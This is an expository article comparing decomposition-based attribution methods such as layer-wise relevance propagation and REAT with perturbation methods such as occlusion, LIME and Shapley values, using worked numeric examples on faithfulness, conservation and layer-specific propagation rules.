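# Decomposition-Based Explanations of Neural Networks: Their Faithfulness and Their Need for Layer-Specific Rules

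## What are decomposition and perturbation explanations?

Decomposition-based methods explain individual outputs of a neural network. They start from a score the network has computed for one input, such as 4 for the class "cat", and divide it among the input's features. Every pixel or word receives a share, and the shares add up to 4. These methods calculate the shares by working through the network's layers. The best known is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced it in July 2015 in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, where they used it to produce heatmaps for image classifiers.

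Perturbation methods instead blank out a word or a patch of the image, run the network again and record how much the score changes. Advocates of decomposition argue that their methods reflect the network's computation more faithfully. But decomposition takes more design work because it needs a rule for every type of layer, whereas a perturbation method can treat the network as a black box.

### Layers, logits and attributions

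A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list, which the next layer takes as its input. The units that produce the individual numbers are neurons, and the number that a neuron puts out for a given input is its activation. The layer types that matter most here are these:

- A fully connected layer computes, for each of its neurons, a weighted sum of all the incoming numbers plus a constant, the bias.
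- A ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers with zero.
- A max-pooling layer returns the largest number in each small group of neighbouring numbers.
- A softmax layer turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

Logits are the scores that enter the final softmax. There is one for each class or, in a language model, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Explanations usually target a logit, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) follows this convention. A probability is an awkward target because it depends on the logits of all classes, so the probability of "cat" can rise just because the logit of "dog" fell.

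An attribution is a set of scores for how much each input feature contributed to a given output. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) consider a network that receives an input x with features x₁ to x_N. Someone picks one output neuron, and the attribution method returns N signed scores, one per feature. A score is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. For images, people usually display the scores as a red and blue heatmap.

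For example, a single neuron with inputs a and b, weights 3 and −2, and no bias computes f = 3a − 2b. At a = 2 and b = 1, the output is 4. How much of that 4 is due to a, and how much to b?

### Perturbation methods

The simplest perturbation method is the leave-one-out score, also called occlusion:

f(x) − f(x without i)

Removing a from the example by setting it to zero lowers the output from 4 to −2, so a scores 6. Removing b instead raises the output from 4 to 6, so b scores −2.

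To use the formula, one must decide what "without" a feature means. Few models can accept an input with a feature missing (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018, *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*), so in practice one replaces the feature with a baseline, a value that stands for its absence, such as zero for a word's vector or grey for a pixel. Du and colleagues warn that the network may treat the replacement itself as evidence. For example, if someone covers part of a photograph with green, the network may treat the green as evidence for grass. The size of the covered area also affects the explanation. When Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares of different sizes across one image, the resulting map centred on the main subject only for the larger squares. The method is also slow, since each feature needs its own run of the network.

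Other perturbation methods remove many features at once. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME switches off random subsets of the features, runs the model on each altered input and fits a simple linear model to the results. Altered inputs count for more in the fit if they are close to the original, and the linear model's weights are the attribution. In the paper's experiments, explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes.

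Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in cooperative game theory in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built their SHAP method on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output when i is added, taken over every order in which the N features could enter an empty input. Equivalently, it is a weighted sum of the changes i makes when it joins each set S of other features. The weight is |S|!(N − |S| − 1)!/N!, the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The values of all features sum to the output for the full input minus the output for the empty input. Computing them exactly requires the output for all 2^N subsets, which Sarpong and Commey judge generally infeasible beyond 20 features.

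### Decomposition methods

A decomposition method assigns each feature a relevance R, its share of the output score, and requires that

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N = f(x)

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) uses this equation as its definition. For a linear function, an obvious way to satisfy it is to read off the terms of the sum. In the example, the terms are 3 × 2 = 6 and −2 × 1 = −2. They sum to 4 and equal the leave-one-out scores.

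A deep network has no such sum over its inputs, so LRP works backwards one layer at a time. It first gives the output neuron a relevance equal to f(x). It then splits that relevance into messages, one for each neuron that feeds the output neuron. A neuron in the middle of the network may feed several neurons above it, and its relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from them. LRP splits that relevance among the neurons one layer down, and repeats this until it reaches the input.

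Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a network of seven neurons. Neurons 1 to 3 are the inputs, neurons 4 to 6 form a hidden layer, and neuron 7 is the output. Input neuron 3 feeds neurons 5 and 6, so its relevance is the sum of the messages from those two. If every neuron's outgoing messages add up to its relevance, then nothing gets lost or added on the way down:

f(x) = R₄ + R₅ + R₆ = R₁ + R₂ + R₃

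Conservation means that the relevance leaving a layer equals the relevance entering it. If this holds at every layer, the input relevances sum to the output.

Conservation does not guarantee that the shares make sense. Bach and colleagues point this out and give a counterexample, which also applies to the neuron above. Suppose we divide the output of 4 in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The sizes are 6 and 2, so a receives 6/8 of the output, which is 3, and b receives 2/8, which is 1. These shares sum to 4, as conservation requires, but they make b appear to have supported the output when it lowered it. Whether the shares make sense therefore depends on the propagation rule, the formula by which a layer divides relevance among its inputs, and different types of layer need different formulas.

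Decomposition can also run forwards. Du and colleagues describe a method for recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. The method follows information through the hidden vectors and writes the prediction as a sum of contributions from each word.

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, Shapley values and LRP all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one term for each feature that is present. The two families differ in how they obtain these terms rather than in the form of their output.

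### Gradient methods

Gradient methods resemble both families. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes very slightly, so it is similar to a perturbation. But computing it takes a backward pass through the layers, as a decomposition does, and that pass gives the gradients for all features at once.

The gradient alone measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, not how much that input contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts capital after ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add more to the final capital if it went into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the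 final capital and the second for only $10,000.

Gradient times input answers the second question by multiplying each gradient by the value of its feature. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes this formally as treating the network as if it were a linear model. Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), instead averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies the average for feature i by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

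The choice of baseline can change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey use the example f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes 1/2 to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), it attributes 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. Both results are valid, because x₁ is already 1 in the second baseline and only x₂ changes between that baseline and the input.

### Why nonlinear layers separate the families

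For f = 3a − 2b at a = 2 and b = 1, every method described so far assigns 6 to a and −2 to b, provided that removing a feature means setting it to zero and that the decomposition splits the score into its signed terms. Under these conditions, the methods agree on any linear function, because removing a feature removes exactly its own term, whatever the values of the other features.

Adding a ReLU after the neuron gives f = max(0, 3a − 2b). At a = 2 and b = 1, the output is still 4. But removing a lowers the weighted sum to −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output therefore drops by 4, whereas it dropped by 6 without the ReLU.

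| Method | Scores for a and b, without ReLU | Scores for a and b, with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6, −2 | 4, −2 |
| Shapley values | 6, −2 | 5, −1 |
| Gradient times input | 6, −2 | 6, −2 |
| Integrated gradients | 6, −2 | 6, −2 |
| Decomposition by signed terms | 6, −2 | 6, −2 |

The Shapley value of a is 5 because a raises the output by 6 when it enters first and by 4 when it enters after b. The leave-one-out scores now sum to 2, although the output is 4.

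The agreement in the lower rows is partly specific to this example. Ancona and colleagues proved that one common version of LRP equals gradient times input on any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. That guarantee does not extend to integrated gradients. With a bias of −2, the neuron outputs 2 at the same point. The ReLU then outputs zero along the first half of the line from the zero baseline to that point, so the integrated gradients scores halve to 3 and −1, while gradient times input still gives 6 and −2.

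In the same paper, Ancona and colleagues proved a more general result about groups of features. Ideally, the attributions of any group would sum to the change in output when the whole group is removed. Leave-one-out, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and a related method called DeepLIFT achieve this for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all five give identical scores. Intuitively, this is because one number per feature cannot record how features interact. Ancona and colleagues also found that a very shallow network for classifying film reviews was nearly linear. All the methods gave equivalent results on it, apparently because each word affected the score independently of its context. Deeper networks are not usually this close to linear.

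### Faithfulness and its two senses

When methods disagree, the usual standard for deciding which to believe is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

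Checking whether explanations are useful to people doesn't show whether they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers that come with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not use human judgement of an explanation's quality to measure faithfulness. They also urge researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

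This still leaves "what the model computes" open to two readings, and much of the dispute between decomposition and perturbation turns on them.

On one reading, an explanation is faithful if it matches the model's input-output behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues use this sense when they ask for "local fidelity", meaning that the explanation should correspond to how the model behaves on inputs near the one being explained. A related requirement is implementation invariance, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states as follows: an attribution must depend only on the function from inputs to outputs, not on how a network implements it.

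On the other reading, an explanation is faithful if it matches the internal steps by which this particular network reached its output. Du and colleagues lean toward this reading when they ask that explanations be faithful to the model's mechanism. They add that methods that treat the model as a black box cannot guarantee this.

The readings would coincide if two models that always make the same predictions had to reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find this assumption in much of the literature, but networks that violate it are easy to construct. Suppose one linear network computes 3a directly, while another computes 3a + 5b in one hidden neuron and 5b in a second, then subtracts the second from the first. Both return 3a for every input, so the leave-one-out score of b is zero in both. Yet the second network processes b in both hidden neurons before the two 5b terms cancel. Sarpong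 and Commey note that, under certain rules, LRP can assign relevance to a feature that has no effect on the output. This is an error by the input-output standard, but someone interested in the internal computation might want to know that the network processed b. Showing that a given rule reports b's role correctly would take a further argument.

The ReLU example has the same ambiguity. The correct score for a is 4, not 6, if the score is meant to measure how far the output would fall without a. If it is meant to measure what a added to the sum that the neuron computed, the correct score is 6, because 4 also depends on how the ReLU behaves on an input that the network never received.

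Experiments cannot settle whether decomposition or perturbation explanations are more faithful without making assumptions that favour one of them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions. A deletion test, for example, removes features in order of attribution and records how the output changes, so it measures input-output behaviour.

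## Why are decompositions said to be more faithful?

The argument for decomposition starts from the problem that a user who sees a strange explanation cannot tell whether the model is behaving strangely or the attribution method has gone wrong. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, wanted to rule out the second possibility with their decomposition method, REAT (recurrent attribution method). In one of their examples, a network for film reviews was 99.97% confident that a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" was negative. REAT attributed the largest share of that prediction to "terribly". This finding is useful only if REAT is faithful. In that case, the network has probably learned to treat "terribly" like "terrible", and its developers know what to fix.

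Du and colleagues say REAT is highly faithful because it works directly on the information that passes from the network's hidden states to its output. They argue that perturbation methods and LIME only approximate the model around one prediction, and that the approximation may not reflect how the model decides. More general arguments for decomposition are that it needs no unnatural inputs, accounts for the whole score, uses no sampling or surrogate model, and takes about one pass through the network.

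### Using the activations of the original run

After each word t, a recurrent network holds a hidden state h_t, a vector that summarises the text so far. The last hidden state h_T determines the logit for class c through a row of weights, z_c = W_c h_T. To split this logit among the words, REAT starts from an update rule that several recurrent architectures share:

h_t = α_t h_(t−1) + e_t

Here e_t is the new evidence from word t, and α_t is the fraction of the old state that survives the step. Both are vectors, and the multiplication works entry by entry. Applying the rule repeatedly, back to an initial state of zero, gives

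h_T = e_T + α_T e_(T−1) + α_T α_(T−1) e_(T−2) + …

Each word's evidence appears once, scaled by the fractions of all later steps. Since e_t equals h_t − α_t h_(t−1), the contribution of word t to the logit is

S_t = W_c [(h_t − α_t h_(t−1)) α_(t+1) … α_T]

The hidden states and the fractions all come from the ordinary forward run.

The GRU (gated recurrent unit) follows this rule exactly. Its update is h_t = u_t h_(t−1) + (1 − u_t) g_t, where g_t is a candidate for the new state and the gate u_t contains numbers between 0 and 1, so α_t is u_t. For example, suppose a GRU with a single-entry hidden state and an output weight of 10 reads the two words "fun" and "tedious". The state after "fun" is 0.8, and at "tedious" the gate is 0.25 and the candidate is −0.4. The final state is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, so the logit is −1. REAT gives "fun" 10 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 2 and "tedious" 10 × 0.75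 × (−0.4) = −3.

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) follows the rule only approximately. Its second vector, the cell state c_t, obeys a rule of this form, with a forget gate f_t as the fraction. But the hidden state is h_t = o_t tanh(c_t), where o_t is the output gate and tanh squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1. Du and colleagues treat tanh(c_t) as if it were c_t, which leads to α_t = f_t o_t / o_(t−1). This approximation is accurate for small cell values (tanh(0.2) is 0.197) but poor for large ones (tanh(2) is 0.964). The formula can also produce values above 1, although the derivation assumes that α_t lies between 0 and 1. For example, if f_t is 0.9 and the output gate opens from 0.4 to 0.8, then α_t is 1.8.

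These errors do not show up in the total. Let P_t be the product of all the fractions after step t. The contribution of word t is then W_c (h_t P_t − h_(t−1) P_(t−1)), and when we add the contributions, everything cancels except W_c h_T, whatever values we choose for α_t. Setting every fraction to 1 gives a version that Du and colleagues call naive, because it ignores forgetting. In the example, this version gives "fun" 8 and "tedious" −9. Setting every fraction to 0 gives "fun" 0 and "tedious" −1. Both pairs sum to the correct logit of −1, so a correct sum is no evidence that the LSTM version has the right fractions.

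REAT uses only numbers from the original run, but even in a GRU, where the fractions are exact, those numbers alone do not determine which word should get which share. "Tedious" added −3 to the logit, and its gate removed 6 of the 8 points that "fun" had added. REAT subtracts those 6 points from the share of "fun", while the naive version subtracts them from the share of "tedious", so "tedious" gets −9. This is also its leave-one-out score, because without "tedious" the network stops after "fun" with a logit of 8, and −1 − 8 = −9. A GRU also computes the gate and the candidate from both the previous state and the current word, so the "new evidence" of a word already depends on the words before it.

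### The REAT experiment

Du and colleagues tested faithfulness on 142 film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, each made of two parts joined by "but". For each review, they deleted the part with the higher attribution and recorded how far the probability of the target class fell. They did not delete single words or phrases, because they had found that removing even an irrelevant word can lower the probability by breaking the grammar. The average falls were as follows, with a bidirectional GRU being a pair of GRUs that process the text in opposite directions:

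| Method | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |
| Gradient times input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Gradient | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| Naive version of REAT | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
| LIME | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.092 |

REAT came first on all three networks. Its lead over gradient times input on the GRU is only 0.010, which could easily be chance with 142 texts, but its lead on the LSTM is much larger. Du and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to having to add up word scores to score a whole phrase. This cannot explain the difference between the methods, because REAT also scores a phrase by adding up its word scores, which can cancel in the same way. REAT's advantage must come from the word scores themselves.

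LIME was the only perturbation method in the comparison. Leave-one-out, if applied to whole parts and measured by probability, would have been impossible to beat, because it selects the part whose deletion lowers the probability most, and the test scores methods by that drop. So the experiment is good evidence that REAT predicts the effect of a deletion better than LIME does on these networks, but it cannot show that decomposition is more faithful than perturbation in general.

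### Unnatural inputs

Perturbation often creates inputs unlike any in the model's training data. Sarpong and Commey give the example of two features that always have equal values in the data. To remove one of them from the input (1, 1), a perturbation method runs the model on (0, 1), a combination that never occurs. Because the training data do not constrain the model's output there, a large change in the output may reflect how the model extrapolates rather than how it used the feature on the real input. LRP and REAT avoid this problem because they run the network only on the original input.

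This is an advantage over perturbation methods that use crude replacements such as grey squares. Sarpong and Commey describe other perturbation methods that fill the gap with values that are likely given the rest of the input, or with the output of a generative model. These inputs stay closer to real data, but the explanation then depends on a second model and its errors.

Some decomposition methods also rely on hypothetical inputs. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, so it needs a baseline just as occlusion does. In LRP, the comparison can be implicit in the propagation rule. Samek and colleagues show that one common rule follows from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a neuron's relevance by a linear function around a reference point where the relevance is almost zero. To find this point, they reduce the inputs that contribute positively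 and leave the others unchanged.

For the neuron 3a − 2b at a = 2 and b = 1, this means holding b at 1 and lowering a to 2/3, where the output reaches zero. The change in a accounts for the entire output of 4, so a receives 4 and b receives 0. If the neuron is in the middle of a network, there may not be any real input that produces the activations 2/3 and 1. The attribution still depends on this reference point, even though the network is never run on it.

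### Accounting for the whole score

Samek and colleagues say decomposition aims to explain what made the function reach a certain value rather than zero. They contrast it with gradient-based sensitivity analysis on a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity analysis highlights parts of the empty street, because motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score, while LRP highlights the scooter, which produced the score. The example supports decomposition over gradients but not over occlusion, because covering part of the empty street does not put a motorbike there.

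Occlusion has more trouble with redundancy. Let y = max(a, b) with a = b = 1, so that the output is 1, and let zero stand for a missing feature. If we remove either feature, the other keeps the output at 1. Leave-one-out occlusion therefore gives both features a score of zero and leaves the whole output unexplained. A decomposition could split the output equally between a and b or assign all of it to one of them, and either would be a possible rule for a max-pooling layer.

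| Method | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decomposition, equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Decomposition, one winner | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The Shapley value of a is 0.5, the average of the 1 it adds when it enters first and the 0 it adds when it enters after b. Shapley values are computed by perturbing the input, yet they account for the whole score. This is true even of KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values from a sample of feature subsets. Sarpong and Commey explain that it imposes the correct total as a fixed constraint. Accounting for the whole score is therefore an advantage of decompositions over leave-one-out, but not over perturbation methods in general.

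It also comes at a price. The maximum, the average and the minimum of a and b all equal 1 at a = b = 1, but they use their inputs very differently:

| Function | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (a + b)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| min(a, b) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

With the maximum, either feature alone is enough. With the average, each supplies half, and with the minimum, both are needed. The leave-one-out scores differ across these cases, but the Shapley values are always 0.5 for each feature. The same is true of any decomposition that treats the two features alike, because it must divide the total of 1 equally between them.

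### Sampling, surrogates and cost

LRP and REAT give the same scores every time, whereas LIME's scores can vary between runs because it samples its altered inputs at random. Estimates of Shapley values from random feature orders also vary. According to Sarpong and Commey, the variance of such an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. LIME's linear model can also be wrong wherever the real model is not linear.

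But repeatable scores can still be wrong. A rule that always assigns the output of max(a, b) to a, even when b is larger, is repeatable, and so is the LSTM version of REAT, which uses approximate fractions. Like decompositions, leave-one-out needs no sampling or surrogate. Its score is the difference between two actual outputs of the model, so it doesn't fit Du and colleagues' description of perturbation methods as local approximations.

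The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need for inputs with many features. LRP takes one forward and one backward pass. Integrated gradients typically takes 20 to 300 steps, according to Sarpong and Commey, and each step needs its own gradient. Leave-one-out takes 41 runs of the model for a 40-word review, including the original run, but more than 50,000 for the pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Speed doesn't in itself make a method more faithful, but computation affects faithfulness indirectly, because people who use perturbation on large inputs have to use bigger patches or fewer samples.

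### Conservation fixes only the sum

The main objection to the argument is that conservation is a weak requirement. It gives one equation for N unknown shares, so with two or more features, infinitely many divisions satisfy it. For example, max(a, b) outputs 1 at a = b = 1, and the shares (s, 1 − s) sum to 1 for every number s, so (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (7, −6) are all allowed. LRP applies the requirement at every layer, which adds equations, but the relevance of a neuron with several inputs can still be divided among them in infinitely many ways.

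One family of LRP rules makes this freedom explicit. The alpha-beta rule that Samek and colleagues describe multiplies a neuron's relevance by α and divides the result among the inputs with positive terms. It multiplies the relevance by −β and divides that among the inputs with negative terms. Relevance is conserved whenever α − β = 1. (This α is a constant that the user chooses and has nothing to do with REAT's fractions.) For 3a − 2b with an output of 4, a receives 4α and b receives −4β:

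| α | β | Share of a | Share of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | −4 |

All three rows use the same activations and weights, and all three sum to 4. Samek and colleagues favour α = 2 and β = 1 partly because these values produce "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", which concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness. Another of their criteria for a good decomposition is how a pixel's relevance relates to its effect on the output. Both this criterion and their main quantitative evidence for LRP are about perturbation. They find that perturbing the regions that LRP ranks highest lowers the classification score faster than perturbing those that sensitivity analysis ranks highest.

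Defenders of decomposition can add requirements until only one division is left. For max(a, b) at a = b = 1, it is enough to require that interchangeable features receive equal shares, which leaves only (0.5, 0.5). But if b is 0.99, the two inputs differ and the requirement no longer settles the matter. Shapley found a set of four requirements that always leaves exactly one answer:

- The shares sum to the total.
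- Interchangeable features receive equal shares.
- A feature that never changes the output receives nothing.
- If we add two games together, the shares add up too.

The Shapley value is the unique division once someone has specified the output for every subset of features. So the best-known way of making the division unique leads to a perturbation method.

### The impossibility theorems

Accounting for the whole score can even make some questions harder to answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who sees an attribution and wants to know how the output would respond to a small change in one feature. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher credit score would raise or lower the predicted risk of default. The applicant must choose between these two hypotheses using only the attribution.

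Bilodeau and colleagues measure success by two probabilities, each taken for the least favourable model. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin achieves 0.5 on both. More generally, guessing always gives a specificity of 1 minus the sensitivity. The main theorem shows that, under the following assumptions, no way of using the attribution can do better than this:

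- **Completeness:** the attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over a baseline distribution, which may consist of a single baseline input.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature receives the attribution that it would receive if its own function were the whole model.
- **A rich class of models:** the class includes models that combine the local behaviour in question with any simple piecewise linear behaviour further away. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.
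- **A distant baseline:** at least part of the baseline distribution lies outside the small range of changes that the user is asking about.

A model with one feature shows why. Take x = 1 and the baseline 0. Let f(x) = x, and let g(x) be 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 1 for both. But raising x slightly from 1 increases f and decreases g. The score depends on the difference between the function's values at two distant points, which doesn't determine the slope at x = 1. If the method is also linear, the example extends to models with many features, because adding functions of the other features doesn't change this score.

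The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME, which are not complete, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

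SHAP is a perturbation method, so these results do not favour one family over the other. They do undermine the idea that a complete account of the score must also be informative about changes to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss LRP. Sarpong and Commey list it as both complete and linear, but it doesn't meet the theorem's definitions in general. LRP's scores sum to f(x), which matches the theorem's total only if the average baseline output is zero. Whether LRP is linear depends on the rule. With α = 1 and β = 0, for example, a receives 4 in the model 3a − 2b but 6 in the model 3a. The theorem also assumes that the attribution depends only on the function, whereas LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

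The one-feature example still applies to LRP. If a rule passes the whole score down to a single input, that input receives 1 under both f and g, however the rule distributes relevance in the layers between. A network can compute g for positive x as 3 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5). If the propagation rule gives the bias of −0.5 its own share of the relevance, x receives −1, and the sign correctly shows that the output falls as x rises. But then the input's share no longer equals the output of 1. In this case, a decomposition cannot both assign the whole score to the input and show the direction of the effect.

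The theorem is about input-output behaviour, so none of this refutes a decomposition meant only to describe the network's internal steps. Anyone offering such a description still needs a reason for choosing one propagation rule over another that conserves the score equally well.

### What perturbation measures directly

Perturbation shows what would happen under a particular change by making the change and measuring the result. In the earlier example, deleting "tedious" raises the logit from −1 to 8. Anyone who can run the network can check this without its weights, its activations or a rule for each type of layer. The same procedure therefore works for a decision tree or for a commercial model whose owner reveals only its outputs. However, the measurement does not establish that the feature would have the same effect under some other change, such as replacing "tedious" with "long".

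Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated runs can answer questions that complete and linear attributions cannot. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, one tries random values within the range of interest and checks whether the output changes. The proof assumes a known limit L on how fast the output can change. If the aim is to detect a change in output of at least ε within a range δ, then n runs succeed with a probability of at least

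1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. However, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a probability above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

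## How are fully connected, ReLU, max-pooling and softmax layers decomposed?

Conservation fixes only the sum of the shares, so each type of layer needs a propagation rule that determines how relevance is divided among its inputs. The obvious choice, a proportional split, gives each input relevance in proportion to its contribution, but it works directly only for a weighted sum. A ReLU can output zero even when its inputs matter, a maximum has no summed terms to use as contributions, and a softmax mixes the scores of all classes.

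The following small network contains all four layer types. It has no biases, and its inputs are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.

| Layer | Computation | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, with ReLU | h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₄ = ReLU(2x₂) | 1, 3, 0, 2 |
| Max-pooling | p₁ = max(h₁, h₂), p₂ = max(h₃, h₄) | 3, 2 |
| Fully connected | A = 2p₁ − p₂, B = p₂ | 4, 2 |
| Softmax | Probabilities of classes A and B | 0.88, 0.12 |

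The task is to divide the logit A = 4 between x₁ and x₂.

### Fully connected layers

Let neuron k compute z_k, the sum of the terms a_j w_jk plus a bias, where a_j is the activation of input j and w_jk is its weight. The basic LRP rule, now usually known as the 0-rule, sends input j the message

(a_j w_jk / z_k) R_k

For the logit A, the terms are 6 and −2, so p₁ receives 6 and p₂ receives −2.

Bach and colleagues point out that this formula needs adapting when z_k is zero. When z_k is close to zero, the formula can give the inputs large opposing shares of relevance. If the terms are 2 and −1.9 and the neuron has a relevance of 1, the inputs receive 20 and −19. Other rules limit these shares. Their effect is easiest to see on h₁, which has terms of 2 and −1. Suppose its relevance is 1.

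- The 0-rule gives x₁ a share of 2 and x₂ a share of −1.
- The epsilon rule adds a constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. With ε = 1, the denominator becomes 2, so the shares are 1 and −0.5.
- The gamma rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before splitting. With γ = 1, the terms become 4 and −1, which sum to 3, so the shares are 4/3 and −1/3.
- The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 ignores negative terms. This positive-only rule gives x₁ the whole 1 and x₂ nothing.

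Of these rules, only the epsilon rule breaks conservation here, because half of the relevance disappears. The loss is greatest for neurons with small sums. With ε = 1, a neuron whose sum is 10 loses 9% of its relevance, while one whose sum is 0.1 loses 91%. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues consider this loss useful because it removes the relevance of neurons with weak or contradictory inputs. In practice, people use much smaller values of ε, such as 0.001.

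The other rules differ mainly in how much weight they give to negative terms. As γ grows, the gamma rule approaches the positive-only rule. The 0-rule behaves like an alpha-beta rule in which each neuron's α is the sum of its positive terms divided by z_k. This α is 2 for h₁, but 20 for a neuron with the terms 2 and −1.9. Fixing α at 1 or 2 therefore limits how far the shares can grow, but gives up the exact proportions of the sum.

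The decomposition must also account for biases. If h₁ had a bias of 1, its sum would be 2, and under the 0-rule half of its relevance would go to the bias instead of the inputs. The input scores would no longer sum to the logit. Bach and colleagues avoid this in one of their examples by spreading the bias evenly over the inputs, but this ignores how much each input contributed.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

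In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) describe the original choice of LRP rules as mainly heuristic and propose a way to derive them. Their method starts from a root point, an input x̃ that resembles x but for which the function outputs zero. The relevance of feature i is the gradient at the root point times xᵢ − x̃ᵢ. In their illustration, the function detects buildings, and the root point is the input photograph with the building blurred. Only the building's pixels differ between the two images, so only they can receive relevance.

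For a whole network, finding a good root point takes a slow search that may fail. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore treats each neuron separately. It assumes that the relevance of neuron k is its activation times a constant c_k. As long as the neuron is active, this is a linear function of its inputs, so the expansion has no error, and input j receives

(a_j − ã_j) w_jk c_k

Here ã_j is the activation of input j at the reference point. Different reference points produce different rules. For h₁, with c = 1, they are:

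| Rule | Reference point (x₁, x₂) | Output of h₁ there |
|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (2/3, 2/3) | 0 |
| Positive-only | (1, 1) | 0 |

Under the gamma rule, for example, x₁ falls from 2 to 2/3, which accounts for 4/3 of the output. The fall in x₂ from 1 to 2/3 accounts for −1/3, because its weight is −1. At the epsilon rule's reference point, h₁ still outputs 0.5, the half that this rule does not distribute.

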